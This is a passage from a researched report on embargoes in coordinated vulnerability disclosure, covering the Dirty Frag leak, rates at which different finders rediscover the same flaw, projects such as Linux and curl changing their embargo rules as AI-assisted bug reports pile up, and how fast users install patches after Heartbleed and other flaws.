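| 5–7 May | | Chen's fix enters the networking developers' public code tree |
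| 7 May | Kim tells linux-distros, with an embargo until 12 May | A third party publishes an exploit for one flaw, and Kim then publishes both |
| 8 May | | The fix for that flaw reaches the main Linux kernel |

The only uncertain date is when the fix entered the public tree. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat give 7 May, while Kim gave 5 May in a message quoted in Schaumann's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026).

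At first the break looked like a leak, because an exploit appeared the same day Kim told dozens of people at the distributions. Kim said only that an unrelated third party had published it. In a Linux.org forum thread, *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, one participant didn't see how an outsider could have got the information and guessed that a member of a hacking group had leaked it.

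That evening a developer who calls himself _SiCk wrote that he had built his exploit from the fix in the public code tree, after another researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly remarked that the fix resembled Copy Fail's. SiCk (2026) denied in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had been in contact with anyone on linux-distros, had access to Kim's work or known about the 12 May date. He apologised to Kim, but said in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that he could not break an embargo he had never entered into. He also said he had not used AI.

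_SiCk's account is believable. His exploit covered only the flaw whose fix had just gone in, whereas anyone with Kim's report would have known about both flaws. The fix can also explain the suspicious timing, because Kim waited to tell the distributions until it was nearly finished, and _SiCk could read it at the same stage. But _SiCk spoke only for his own exploit, and wrote that it was "at least one" of those in circulation, so his statement does not rule out a leak by someone else.

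Sam James, a developer at the Gentoo distribution, thanked him for correcting the record. James thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits, which AI tools are making even easier.

Kim had posted patches publicly a week before this embargo began. By custom, Linux kernel maintainers deliberately post fixes in the open without saying that they concern security, and expect the security relevance to stay unclear for a while. Four years before this embargo, *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2022) described how this practice conflicts with the linux-distros rule that a public fix makes a flaw public. Solar Designer warned that making an exception for the kernel would leave most Linux users exposed to flaws that some attackers could infer from the public messages. He liked none of the solutions he listed.

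Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the Dirty Frag embargo protected only Kim's exploit code. The flaw itself was never really secret, they argue, because the patches on netdev described it well enough for a specialist to narrow it down within hours. This slightly overstates the case, since the first patch was public for eight days before anyone is known to have published an attack, and that happened only after Spengler had drawn attention to the later fix. A fix that few people have noticed is safer than a published exploit, although nobody can tell how many of those people are attackers.

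By 7 May, developers had finished a fix for one of the flaws but not the other, and the distributions had no updates ready for users to install. They had expected to do that work in the next five days. On 8 May, Microsoft reported a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

### Which days an early break takes away

The number of days lost when an embargo breaks early is a poor guide to the harm. If an embargo is counted from the first private report to the planned publication, the Meltdown and Spectre embargo lost 6 of 222 days, the DNS embargo lost 16 of 140, Heartbleed's lost 2 of 8, and Dirty Frag's lost 5 of 13. The DNS embargo lost the most days, but every vendor had released its patch by the time it broke. The five days lost from Dirty Frag's embargo were the only ones on which the distributions knew they had work to do.

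The risk that an embargo will break is a reason to give early notice to the people who have to ship the fix, even though each of them could leak it. Of the four embargoes, only the DNS one ended partly because of an insider. Public repairs revealed Meltdown and Dirty Frag, and Heartbleed came out early because a second finder had reported it. Four famous cases are too few to show how common each route is, but they suggest that limiting who knows about a flaw protects less than it appears to, especially when the developers repair the flaw in public.

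The independent finders in these cases all behaved well. De Boer kept quiet for weeks, and Codenomicon, Chen and the Meltdown and Spectre teams reported what they had found. But an attacker who found one of these flaws would have had every reason to keep it secret, and so would be missing from these histories. When a second finder comes forward, others may therefore have found the flaw without reporting it. This is more likely if people often find the same flaws, and Kroah-Hartman told iTnews that duplicate reports now arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

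### Rules for a broken embargo

The usual rule is to publish immediately, because staying silent no longer keeps the details from attackers. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat add that defenders are better off with one reliable account than with second-hand summaries of a leaked exploit.

Participants still have to decide when to treat an embargo as broken. The OpenSSL developers acted when a second private report arrived, although nothing was public yet. They had a patch, so publishing early had little downside for them. The companies handling Meltdown and Spectre waited until the press was close to the truth. Kim settled the question in advance. When he told linux-distros about Dirty Frag, he and the distributions agreed that he would publish his exploit if a third party published one during the embargo. He checked with their maintainers on the day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow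 Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that he released his document at their request.

The drawback of the agreement was that Kim's release revealed both flaws, while _SiCk's exploit had used only one. The kernel had no patch for the other, and the release included a working program that combined the two. The security instructor Yee Ching Tok, quoted in Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), explained that neither flaw was reliable enough on its own, but together they gave an attacker immediate control of most distributions.

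Kim was right to announce both flaws. A patch for the second had been on netdev since 29 April, and administrators who protected themselves only against the first would have thought they were safe. Releasing the exploit the same day is harder to justify, because administrators did not need it to learn which parts of Linux to switch off. Kim could have sent it privately to defenders who wanted it for testing and published it a few days later.

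The other rule is to release mitigations, which are temporary protections that do not repair the flaw, before the patch is ready. For Dirty Frag, administrators could stop Linux from loading the affected components. AlmaLinux (2026) published instructions on 7 May and considered this safe for most machines because few use those components. Machines that did use them would lose IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, or access to the AFS network file system.

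Mitigations can also leave people overconfident. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat saw teams treat machines as safe from Dirty Frag because they had applied the temporary mitigation for Copy Fail, which disables a different component and does not protect against Dirty Frag.

AlmaLinux also released patches quickly. The project would normally wait for Red Hat, but its technical committee decided to ship first. Volunteers tested the new kernels, and AlmaLinux moved them into general release on the afternoon of 8 May, less than a day after Kim's announcement. Once the matter was urgent, one distribution did in about a day much of the work for which the embargo had allotted five days. Larger distributions with more versions to support were still working on their patches.

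Developers who rush out a patch after a leak have less time to catch mistakes in it, and mistakes can happen even before an embargo breaks. On 13 May Kim announced that one of the Dirty Frag fixes had accidentally opened another flaw, which he thought had existed for about nine days. Early publication didn't cause that flaw, because developers had accepted the fix before the embargo broke.

### Reporting to governments

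Laws can require that more people be told about a flaw, whatever its finder wants. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this on security grounds.

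Under this duty, many more officials learn of unfixed flaws, and one careless agency could expose them all. But the duty applies only when some attackers already know about a flaw. Nobody had evidence of attacks using Heartbleed before 7 April 2014, so the duty would not apply to a similar embargo today. The added danger is that a leak would spread knowledge of a flaw from a few attackers to many.

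China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, go further. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China can therefore warn a foreign vendor, but probably can't bring in a foreign coordinator or a list like linux-distros. Late in 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw, and the company had reported it to the software's developers.

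Mandatory reporting could give a state that also carries out cyberattacks a list of flaws before patches exist. This matters most for long embargoes with many participants. Intel told some large customers about Meltdown and Spectre in advance, reportedly including Chinese companies, but did not tell US-CERT until the news was public. China's 2021 rules would require a Chinese computer maker that received such a warning about its own products to inform the government within two days, possibly months before the embargo ended.

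## How often do others find the same flaw?

A long embargo does users little harm if others almost never find the same flaw, but a great deal if someone else usually finds it within weeks, as Codenomicon did with Heartbleed.

Researchers express this risk as a rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second party finds independently within a given time. Published rates range from under 1% to 40%, and both extremes come from the same study. Much of the variation depends on whom the researchers counted as a second finder and how much time they allowed for rediscovery.

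### A stockpile of secret exploits

Groups that hoard flaws rarely let outsiders study the collection. RAND, an American research organisation, got access to one, and Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed it in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The collection belonged to a private research group that they call BUSBY. Ablon's slides of the same title describe the group as a proxy for a nation-state. The records cover 207 flaws and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended.

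Ablon and Bogart wanted to inform the debate over whether the US government should keep flaws for its own operations or report them to vendors. If rivals already hold the same flaws, keeping them secret gains the government little and leaves the public open to attack. An embargo raises the same problem over a shorter period.

The researchers used survival analysis to estimate how long flaws stay unknown to the public after someone discovers them. The average was 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual flaws varied much more. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years.

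The researchers also checked whether a flaw's lifespan depended on its type, the platform, the kind of exploit, or whether the source code was open. None of these clearly mattered, but relatively few flaws in the data had died, so the researchers may have missed a real effect. Flaws that came from outside sellers had an average lifespan of only 1.4 years. The sellers also knew about those flaws and may have had other customers.

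Ablon and Bogart calculated rediscovery rates by dividing the 14 years into equal intervals and measuring the share of the stockpile that other people found and disclosed in each. The median was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Treating all 14 years as one interval gave 40%. The one-year rates had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than their median, so a holder could not assume that the rate in a given year would be close to the median.

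The published 90-day rate of 0.87% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that someone rediscovers an embargoed flaw before its deadline, which is commonly 90 days. The rate describes a stockpile, which includes old flaws that have already gone unnoticed for years. An embargoed flaw is new, and Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws other people discover often become public within their first year. Their survival figures allow a rough correction. If a quarter of new flaws become public within 1.51 years, and the same share of the remaining flaws becomes public each day, about 4.6% become public in the first 90 days. That is about five times the published rate, although it may include some flaws that were published by their own finder.

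BUSBY is only one group, and its records cover only flaws with exploits, so they may not represent flaws in general. The data also stop in 2016, and flaws from after 2008 were already becoming public faster than earlier ones. A bigger limitation is that RAND counted a flaw as dead only when it became public. If a foreign intelligence service found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, RAND would still have counted the flaw as alive. The true rate of rediscovery by anyone must therefore be at least as high as RAND's figures, and could be much higher.

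### Flaws that people report twice

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied records of reported flaws, as opposed to hoarded ones, in several products, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. They counted how many of these flaws more than one party had found. Their estimate of the rediscovery rate was higher than earlier ones, which had ranged from 1% to 9%.

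The first edition, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws. For 15% to 20% of them, at least one other party independently found the same flaw within a year. The rate for Android flaws was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. Herr and colleagues combined these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using. They concluded that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

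That October Herr and colleagues published a revised edition covering just over 2,600 flaws. The rate was now 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. They described these results as largely in line with the original ones. This is fair for their main claim, because 12.7% is still above the old range of 1% to 9%. But the dataset had shrunk by about two-fifths, and the new overall rate was below the range they had given in July.

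The abstract of the revised edition leaves out the claim about the NSA, which was the weakest part of the first edition. That claim applied a rediscovery rate from public bug reports to an estimate of the size of a secret stockpile. Ablon and Bogart had data from an actual stockpile, and their one-year rate was about a third of the rate in the July edition.

Herr also presented figures alongside Ablon at the Black Hat conference in 2017, broken down by product.

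| Product | Years | Flaws in the sample | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| All four | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

The Chrome figure is puzzling. It is 6.2% here and 10.8% in the October edition, while the July edition had 12.57% within just 60 days. On a sample of this size, the difference between 6.2% and 10.8% is about 80 duplicates, enough to explain the whole difference between the overall rates of 10.1% and 12.7%. The same team got all three Chrome rates in one year, so the result must depend heavily on how they select flaws and match duplicates.

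The differences between products are probably at least partly real, but the samples are small. One more duplicate would have raised OpenSSL's rate from 2.4% to 3.5%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The rates cover different lengths of time. Few people report a flaw once a patch is out, so vendors receive most duplicate reports in the weeks before the patch. In the revised edition, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the original disclosure. According to Schoen's later figures, Chrome's developers took about 30 days on average to release a fix. Chrome's 10.8% therefore accumulated mostly over weeks, while BUSBY's 5.76% took a year. If the 60% holds for Chrome alone, someone else found at least 6.5% of its flaws within a month.

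The two studies also covered different groups of finders. Ablon divides finders into a public group of vendors and bounty hunters, a private group of governments and their contractors, and another private group of adversaries and criminals. RAND measured how often the public group found flaws that a government-style group already had, while Herr and colleagues measured how often members of the public group found the same flaws as each other.

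Bounty hunters compete for the same rewards in the same products, so they should often find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups like BUSBY look for different kinds of flaws than bounty hunters do and use different techniques. Fuzzing, for example, which automatically feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, tends to turn up different mistakes than reading the code does.

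Whether an embargo is wise depends partly on how often attackers already know about the flaws that good-faith researchers report. Neither study measured this, because attackers do not report the flaws they find. If attackers work the way BUSBY does, duplicate reports overstate the danger from any one attacker, but there are many attackers, and a single one can harm users.

Before language models, there was perhaps a 5% to 20% chance that someone else would find a newly found flaw in popular software and make it known during a typical embargo. The lower end comes from the rough correction to RAND's data, and the upper end is close to the rate for Android. The chance that an attacker had the flaw is unknown and could have been above or below this range.

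### Many people with the same tools

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap in their data. Software may contain so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, or each flaw may be very hard to find, or both. AI tools weaken both explanations, because they make flaws easier to find and may lead different people to the same ones.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two teams each find 20 of them at random. On average, each team will have found 2% of the flaws the other found. If better tools let each team find 200, the overlap rises to 20%. It also rises to 20% if each team still finds only 20 but both use a tool that steers them towards the same 100 flaws.

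Maintainers began comparing their experiences of this in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley started it on 28 April 2026 with doubts about embargoing flaws that researchers find with language models. He was partly worried that details of a secret flaw might eventually appear in someone else's session, because the companies that run the models use customers' prompts and the models' answers as training data.

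This would be a leak rather than a rediscovery, and it seems too slow to matter yet. Stanley reported the next day that colleagues estimated new data takes about six months to reach a public model, while his projects keep nothing secret for more than 90 days. He did not trust every service to keep taking that long.

Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, thought the biggest risk was parallel discovery. He argued that anyone who asks a model a similar question should get a similar result, so such flaws "should be considered already publicly known". Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, agreed and said he had predicted the end of embargoes several months earlier. He also argued that finding these flaws doesn't require the best models, because a determined attacker can run a small one several times. He wrote that bigger models are faster, but that only defenders need the speed. His claim about speed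 is too strong, because an attacker also benefits from finding a flaw before someone fixes it.

Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to his team while the flaws were still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman also told iTnews that he saw the same thing happening with the Linux kernel.

The thread's only estimate of how common this is comes from Douglas Bagnall, who wrote on 21 May that Samba, a project that makes file-sharing software, was seeing "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs reported more than once. He added that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. If that is right, the duplicates come from people finding the same real flaws rather than from models repeating the same false alarm.

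A third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression. He gave no counts or time period, and Samba is a different kind of software from the products in their study.

Even if the increase is real, it does not show that models lead people to the same flaws, because more searchers alone could produce it. Suppose an average of λ other people find each flaw, at random. The share of flaws with at least one other finder is then 1 − e^(−λ), and a rate of 12.7% corresponds to a λ of about 0.14. Three times as many searchers, looking in the same places as before, would raise the rate to about 33%.

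That much growth in the number of finders is plausible. In May 2026, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which makes the widely used DNS server BIND, was handling reports at more than ten times its historic rate, according to its *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026). Some of these reports came from ISC's own AI searches, and many of the total were invalid.

The timing of reports is better evidence that searchers are converging on the same flaws. If they came across flaws at random over several months, few would report the same one on the same day. When same-day reports happen repeatedly, the searchers are probably responding to the same event, such as the release of a new model or the publication of a similar flaw.

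One contributor, posting as ROI AI from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common because they had sent about a dozen reports to a major project without hearing that any were duplicates. If a third of that project's valid flaws had two reporters each, about a quarter of the reports would be duplicates, and the chance that none of twelve reports was a duplicate would be about 3%. This is some evidence that Samba's rate does not apply everywhere. However, Bachmeyer, who suspected that the poster was a machine advertising a product, replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so the lack of duplicate notices may mean little.

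### Is a findable flaw already public?

Bachmeyer's conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a third of Samba's valid bugs had more than one reporter, two-thirds had only one. Attackers may have known about some of those, but publishing a report would have alerted every attacker at once, including those who had never looked at Samba's code. The time and money a search takes also matter, as Dahlman pointed out and some of Stanley's colleagues agreed. They argued that calling a flaw trivial because a model found it is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

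The better argument against these embargoes is that they slow down repairs. Stanley described projects "bursting at the seams" with private reports. Handling them all in secret was causing accidents that broke embargoes before the distributions were ready. If the reports were public, many more people could help with the fixes. His developers had also come to rely on public AI services and resisted being told they couldn't use them for secret work. Bachmeyer combined the two points, arguing that a maintainer cannot know who else has found the flaw with the same tool and kept quiet, so it makes little sense to accept a slower fix to protect a secret that others may already know.

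ROI AI objected that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, whereas public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Both sides describe real problems. An embargo makes sense for a flaw that few people would find and that takes an hour to fix. It makes much less sense when an overworked team would leave the report in a private queue for two months.

Bagnall thought that language models also made it more important for everyone to release a patch at the same time, because the models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack. That is a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if maintainers stop trying to keep flaws secret for long. Stanley largely kept his original position. He would continue reminding his colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary and to be careful about what they typed into public models.

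### Linux changes its rules

On 20 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out on the list that the maintainers of Linux and of several DNS servers seemed to share Stanley's view. The Linux kernel's written policy had already changed.

Even before that change, the rules made an exception for flaws that were easy to find. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to report a flaw privately unless it is already public or trivial to discover. Its example is a result from a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. In 2026, the question was whether a language model counts as such a tool.

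On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, provided the finder had used more or less standard tools and not the resources of a nation-state. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this was "only 99.9% true". In his experience with such tools, results depend heavily on luck and on how a person guides the model, so a few finders might have something nobody else could reproduce. He wanted an exception for them but didn't know how to word it, because most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. He also gave the most specific evidence of duplication in the kernel, saying that up to three reports of the same flaw had arrived within two days.

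The documentation for Linux 7.1 now tells bug reporters to treat AI-assisted findings as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports the stated reason, which is that several researchers find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. The documentation tells bug reporters to send these findings to the developers responsible for the affected part of the kernel, not to the private security list.

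Torvalds announced the change on 17 May and complained of "enormous duplication" on the private list. Some of that duplication has little to do with embargoes. He wrote that people on the list spend their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone fixed the bug a week or a month ago. Someone who reports a bug that was already fixed has not discovered a secret flaw, and may have been running a tool on old code. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* adds that reporters cannot see what others have sent to a private list. With a public tracker, some would have seen an existing report and not sent their own.

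These complaints therefore don't give a rediscovery rate, because three reports in two days is a maximum and neither Tarreau nor Torvalds said how many of the kernel's flaws had only one finder. The new rule could still make sense for Linux. It already posted most of its fixes in public without saying which ones concerned security, so it had less secrecy to lose than a project that prepares its fixes in private.

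### The DNS maintainers

Developers of several DNS servers discussed the same issue at a conference in May 2026. In *Brace for Upgrades*, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) warned operators to expect updates as often as every two weeks. A slide on embargoes and early notification begins "If LLM found it once …" and then lists the risk of independent rediscovery and embargoes that are not upheld.

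The slides have no figures for duplicates, but they show how much searching had increased. BIND had 8 CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws, in all of 2025 and 11 in 2026 by 20 May. Over the same periods, Unbound, another DNS server, went from 3 to 11, and PowerDNS and its companion program dnsdist went from 8 to 30. Fewer than 10% of reports for BIND and about 5% of those for PowerDNS were valid, and BIND's developers still had some 500 findings from their own searches to check.

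In practice, ISC has given up only part of its secrecy. It now publishes the tests that reproduce a flaw at the same time as the fix, because it considers them mostly discoverable with a language model anyway. It also expects to include security fixes in every monthly release, whereas it used to limit itself informally to one security release a quarter. But ISC still writes its fixes in a private repository and moves them to the public one just before release, to protect users from early disclosure. Its developers evidently think that most attackers, or at least enough to justify a few weeks of secrecy, have not yet found the flaws they are fixing.

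### curl takes lesser reports in public

The curl project makes a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the library has around thirty billion installations. Since 26 October 2026, the project has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, but flaws of high or critical severity stay private. Stenberg explains the new procedure in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and other posts on his blog. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity, so most of curl's security work now happens in public.

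Other projects have decided that AI has made secrecy pointless, but Stenberg attributes this change to workload. He writes that it is "entirely triggered by the current avalanche of vulnerability reports" and that the maintainers are close to their limit. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use each flaw and regards this as an unavoidable drawback, which suggests he doesn't think attackers already know about the flaws.

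In March 2023, before the avalanche, Stenberg had already suggested handling lesser flaws through ordinary public code changes, though he then wanted to leave out any mention of security. Gustafsson (2023), in *Proposed SECURITY-PROCESS updates*, objected that the team might publish a flaw as low severity and later discover that its severity was high.

Stenberg now replies that researchers almost never understate the flaws they report. That is probably true, but curl's security team could also understate a flaw. Under the curl policy, someone who is unsure how severe a flaw is can report it privately, and the team then asks for a public report if it judges the severity to be low or medium. The team makes that judgement while it is overloaded, and if it underrates a serious flaw, the public report would reveal the flaw weeks before the release that fixes it.

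Stenberg's posts contain some evidence on rediscovery. He warns researchers that their report may be a duplicate the curl team has already seen seven times. He also describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who search for similar mistakes as soon as curl announces a set of fixes. Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag in much the same way, by looking for flaws similar to Copy Fail. After each announcement, many people search the same code at once, so a flaw close to a recently published one is likely to have several finders, whatever the average rate of rediscovery.

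The most serious flaws still get an embargo, even when AI probably found them. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with the company's new scanner. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and the curl team rated it high severity. Stenberg writes that the team wanted to be careful and follow its procedures, so it did not publish at once but shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. For flaws like this, curl's policy is to prepare the fix in a private branch, make it public no more than 48 hours before the release, and warn the Linux distributions up to seven days ahead.

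## How fast do users install a patch?

A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Patch uptake, the share of affected machines that have a patch at a given time, usually climbs steeply for a week or two, then slowly for months. It may level off before it reaches 100%, leaving some machines that are never patched.

The curve bends because quick owners patch first, so the machines still exposed increasingly belong to owners who are slow or will never act. Suppose 80% of the machines with Ana's image library update quickly, so that every three days half of those still waiting get her patch. Another 15% belong to companies that test updates first, and every 30 days half of those still waiting get it. The last 5% never get it. After a week, 34% of all the machines are still exposed, after 30 days 13%, and after 90 days 7%.

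This makes it risky to project the early pace forward. Rescorla studied a 2002 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and fitted a curve in which half of the remaining unpatched servers got the patch every 6.3 days. At that pace, only about one server in 700 would have been left unpatched after two months. But he saw almost no patching after the first month of each burst, according to the review of earlier work in *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015).

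### Web servers after Heartbleed

Researchers could measure this curve unusually well for Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that became public on 7 April 2014, because anyone could test a server for it from outside. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues sent servers an empty request that broke the protocol's rules (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). A patched server ignored the request, while a vulnerable one sent back a few bytes of meaningless padding, so the test never touched private data. They repeated the test for two months on the million most popular websites and on random samples of 1% of the internet's public addresses.

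"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular sites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable when the bug was disclosed. This is an estimate because the paper's scans began two days later, when 11.5% of these sites were still vulnerable. That means the owners of between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites had acted within 48 hours. The most popular sites were faster, and all but five of the top 100 were safe within 22 hours.

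On 4 June, 3.1% of the popular sites remained vulnerable. Most of the drop since the first scan had come within two weeks, and the share barely changed between 26 April and early June. The true figures were slightly higher, because a bug made the scanner count some servers as safe when they failed to answer in time. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

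Across the wider internet, the vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell unevenly from 6.0% to 1.9%. In a single day in late April it dropped from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few hosting companies patched their machines in bulk. Two days after disclosure, ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers. Even when the patching curve for millions of machines looks smooth, it can therefore depend on a small number of administrators, any one of whom can noticeably change it.

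When the researchers scanned all public addresses on 24 April, they found almost 589,000 machines still vulnerable, 56% of which were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls, storage boxes and security cameras. An administrator can install a new version of OpenSSL on a server, but the owner of a camera has to wait for its manufacturer to release an update, if it ever does. Durumeric and colleagues thought administrators probably had no way to patch many of these devices at the time.

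Installing the patch also didn't undo an earlier theft. An attacker could have used Heartbleed to copy a site's private encryption key, so security specialists advised owners to replace their keys and the certificates issued for them. Only 10% of the popular sites that were vulnerable at the first scan replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the same key, which made the replacement useless. On a patching curve, all of these sites would count as repaired once they were patched.

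### Telling operators directly

Heartbleed was heavily publicized, and the researchers wanted to know whether operators who still hadn't patched would respond to a direct message. They took the servers that were still vulnerable after two and a half weeks, excluded embedded devices, and looked up an email contact for each network. They then randomly divided the contacts into two groups. On 28 April, they emailed each contact in one group a list of its network's vulnerable machines and a link to instructions, and they did the same for the other group on 7 May.

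After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second group, which had not yet been emailed, a relative increase of 47%. Once the second group was emailed, it caught up, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. Durumeric and colleagues counted a contact as having begun to patch as soon as one machine on its list was safe, so some of the 57% may have left most of their machines unpatched.

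Seventeen operators who had replied warmly also answered a short survey. All of them had known about Heartbleed and had already acted on it. They usually explained that their own scans had missed the machines still on the list or that the machines belonged to customers. Seventeen friendly respondents are hardly a representative sample, but their answers fit the experiment's results and suggest that a list of specific addresses helps operators who have already patched every machine they know about.

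Attacks can also prompt owners to patch. Nappa and colleagues recount that researchers who followed the machines infected by the Code Red worm in 2001 saw slow patching, then a burst two weeks later when the worm began to spread again. Rescorla saw a similar burst after attackers released a worm for the OpenSSL flaw he was studying. In all these cases, the owners had been able to patch for weeks, and more of them did so once it seemed more urgent or they knew more about their own machines.

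### Software that updates itself

Researchers can't remotely scan somebody's laptop for an old PDF reader, so Nappa and colleagues used records from people who ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. These showed which program files had arrived on 8.4 million Windows computers over the five years ending in 2012. The researchers matched the files to 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs and used survival analysis to estimate how long the flaws remained on people's computers.

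| Program | Versions that updated automatically | Days to patch half the computers | Days to patch 90% | Share of updates that ever reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 37% | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 0% | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 | 689 | 5% |

Each number of days is a median over only the updates that reached that mark before the data ended. Firefox looks quicker than Chrome at 90% because only 39% of its updates got that far. The headline median of 45 days to patch half the computers across all ten programs also appears to leave out the 22% of updates that never reached half. Including them would make the median longer, though still under 100 days.

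Chrome's silent updates clearly helped, but Firefox patches reached half the computers in 36 days even though almost none of its versions updated automatically, probably because people open a browser every day and see its prompts. Across the ten programs, versions that updated silently took 27 days to reach half the computers, and versions that needed the user's help took 41. Some programs switched to silent updates only late in the study period, so other changes may explain part of that gap. Security analysts, whom the researchers identified by the tools they had installed, also patched faster, taking 18 days.

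Chrome updates itself, so it is surprising that some copies took so long to get the patch. Dübendorfer and colleagues earlier found that 97% of Chrome browsers were up to date within 21 days of a release. But they counted browsers visiting Google's sites, whereas Nappa and colleagues counted every installed copy, including those people had stopped opening.

An unused copy is still dangerous if an attacker can get it to open a file. Half the computers with the Flash browser plugin also had Adobe Air, which had its own copy of the Flash code. A user could update the plugin, believe they were safe, and then click on a video that opened in the old copy. The researchers showed that this kind of attack would work, and that a malicious browser add-on could replace a new version of Adobe Reader's code with an old one.

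For 54 flaws with a recorded exploit, they also checked what share of computers were safe when the exploit appeared. The median was at most 14%.

These numbers are dated, since Adobe has retired Flash and browsers now generally update themselves. The sample also covered only people with one company's security software, more than half of them in the United States. The researchers could not tell when someone had uninstalled a program, so they counted some computers as exposed that no longer were. Even at the time, Windows itself was patched much faster than most of the programs in the table. Gkantsidis and colleagues analysed requests from 300 million users of Windows Update and found that 80% received a patch within 24 hours. Their figure excludes computers with automatic updating switched off, a setting Nappa and colleagues describe as common practice in companies.

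### Fixes that have not reached the product

All these curves start when users can get a patch. Software that contains other people's code first goes through the upstream patch gap that Willis described. After a chip maker fixes a driver, for example, a phone maker has to merge the fix into its own version, test it on each model and send out an update. Until then, the phone's owners can't install the fix.

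This wait can be much longer than any standard embargo. Nappa and colleagues cite a median of 30 to 40 weeks for patches to Android's kernel and device drivers, which took that long because phone makers were responsible for delivering them. Their own data included 80 flaws in code that two desktop programs shared. For only seven of these flaws did both programs get a patch on the same day. The median gap between the two patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118.

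Much of this happened between products of the same company. Mozilla makes both Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, and for 69 flaws the two shared, it always released the Firefox patch first or on the same day. In 2011, when attackers were already using a flaw that affected both Flash Player and Reader, Adobe began patching Reader six days after Flash Player.

When two products share a flaw, a gap between their patches is more dangerous than users being slow to install one, because the first patch shows attackers what to look for in the other product, whose users have nothing to install yet. In Nappa and colleagues' data, this gap was often about as long as attackers took to produce an exploit. Copy Fail followed the same pattern in Linux.

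Willis hoped that Project Zero's early notices would also let outsiders measure how long a fix takes to reach a device, which he considered especially important when the fix never arrives.

### Company networks, from WannaCry to 2025

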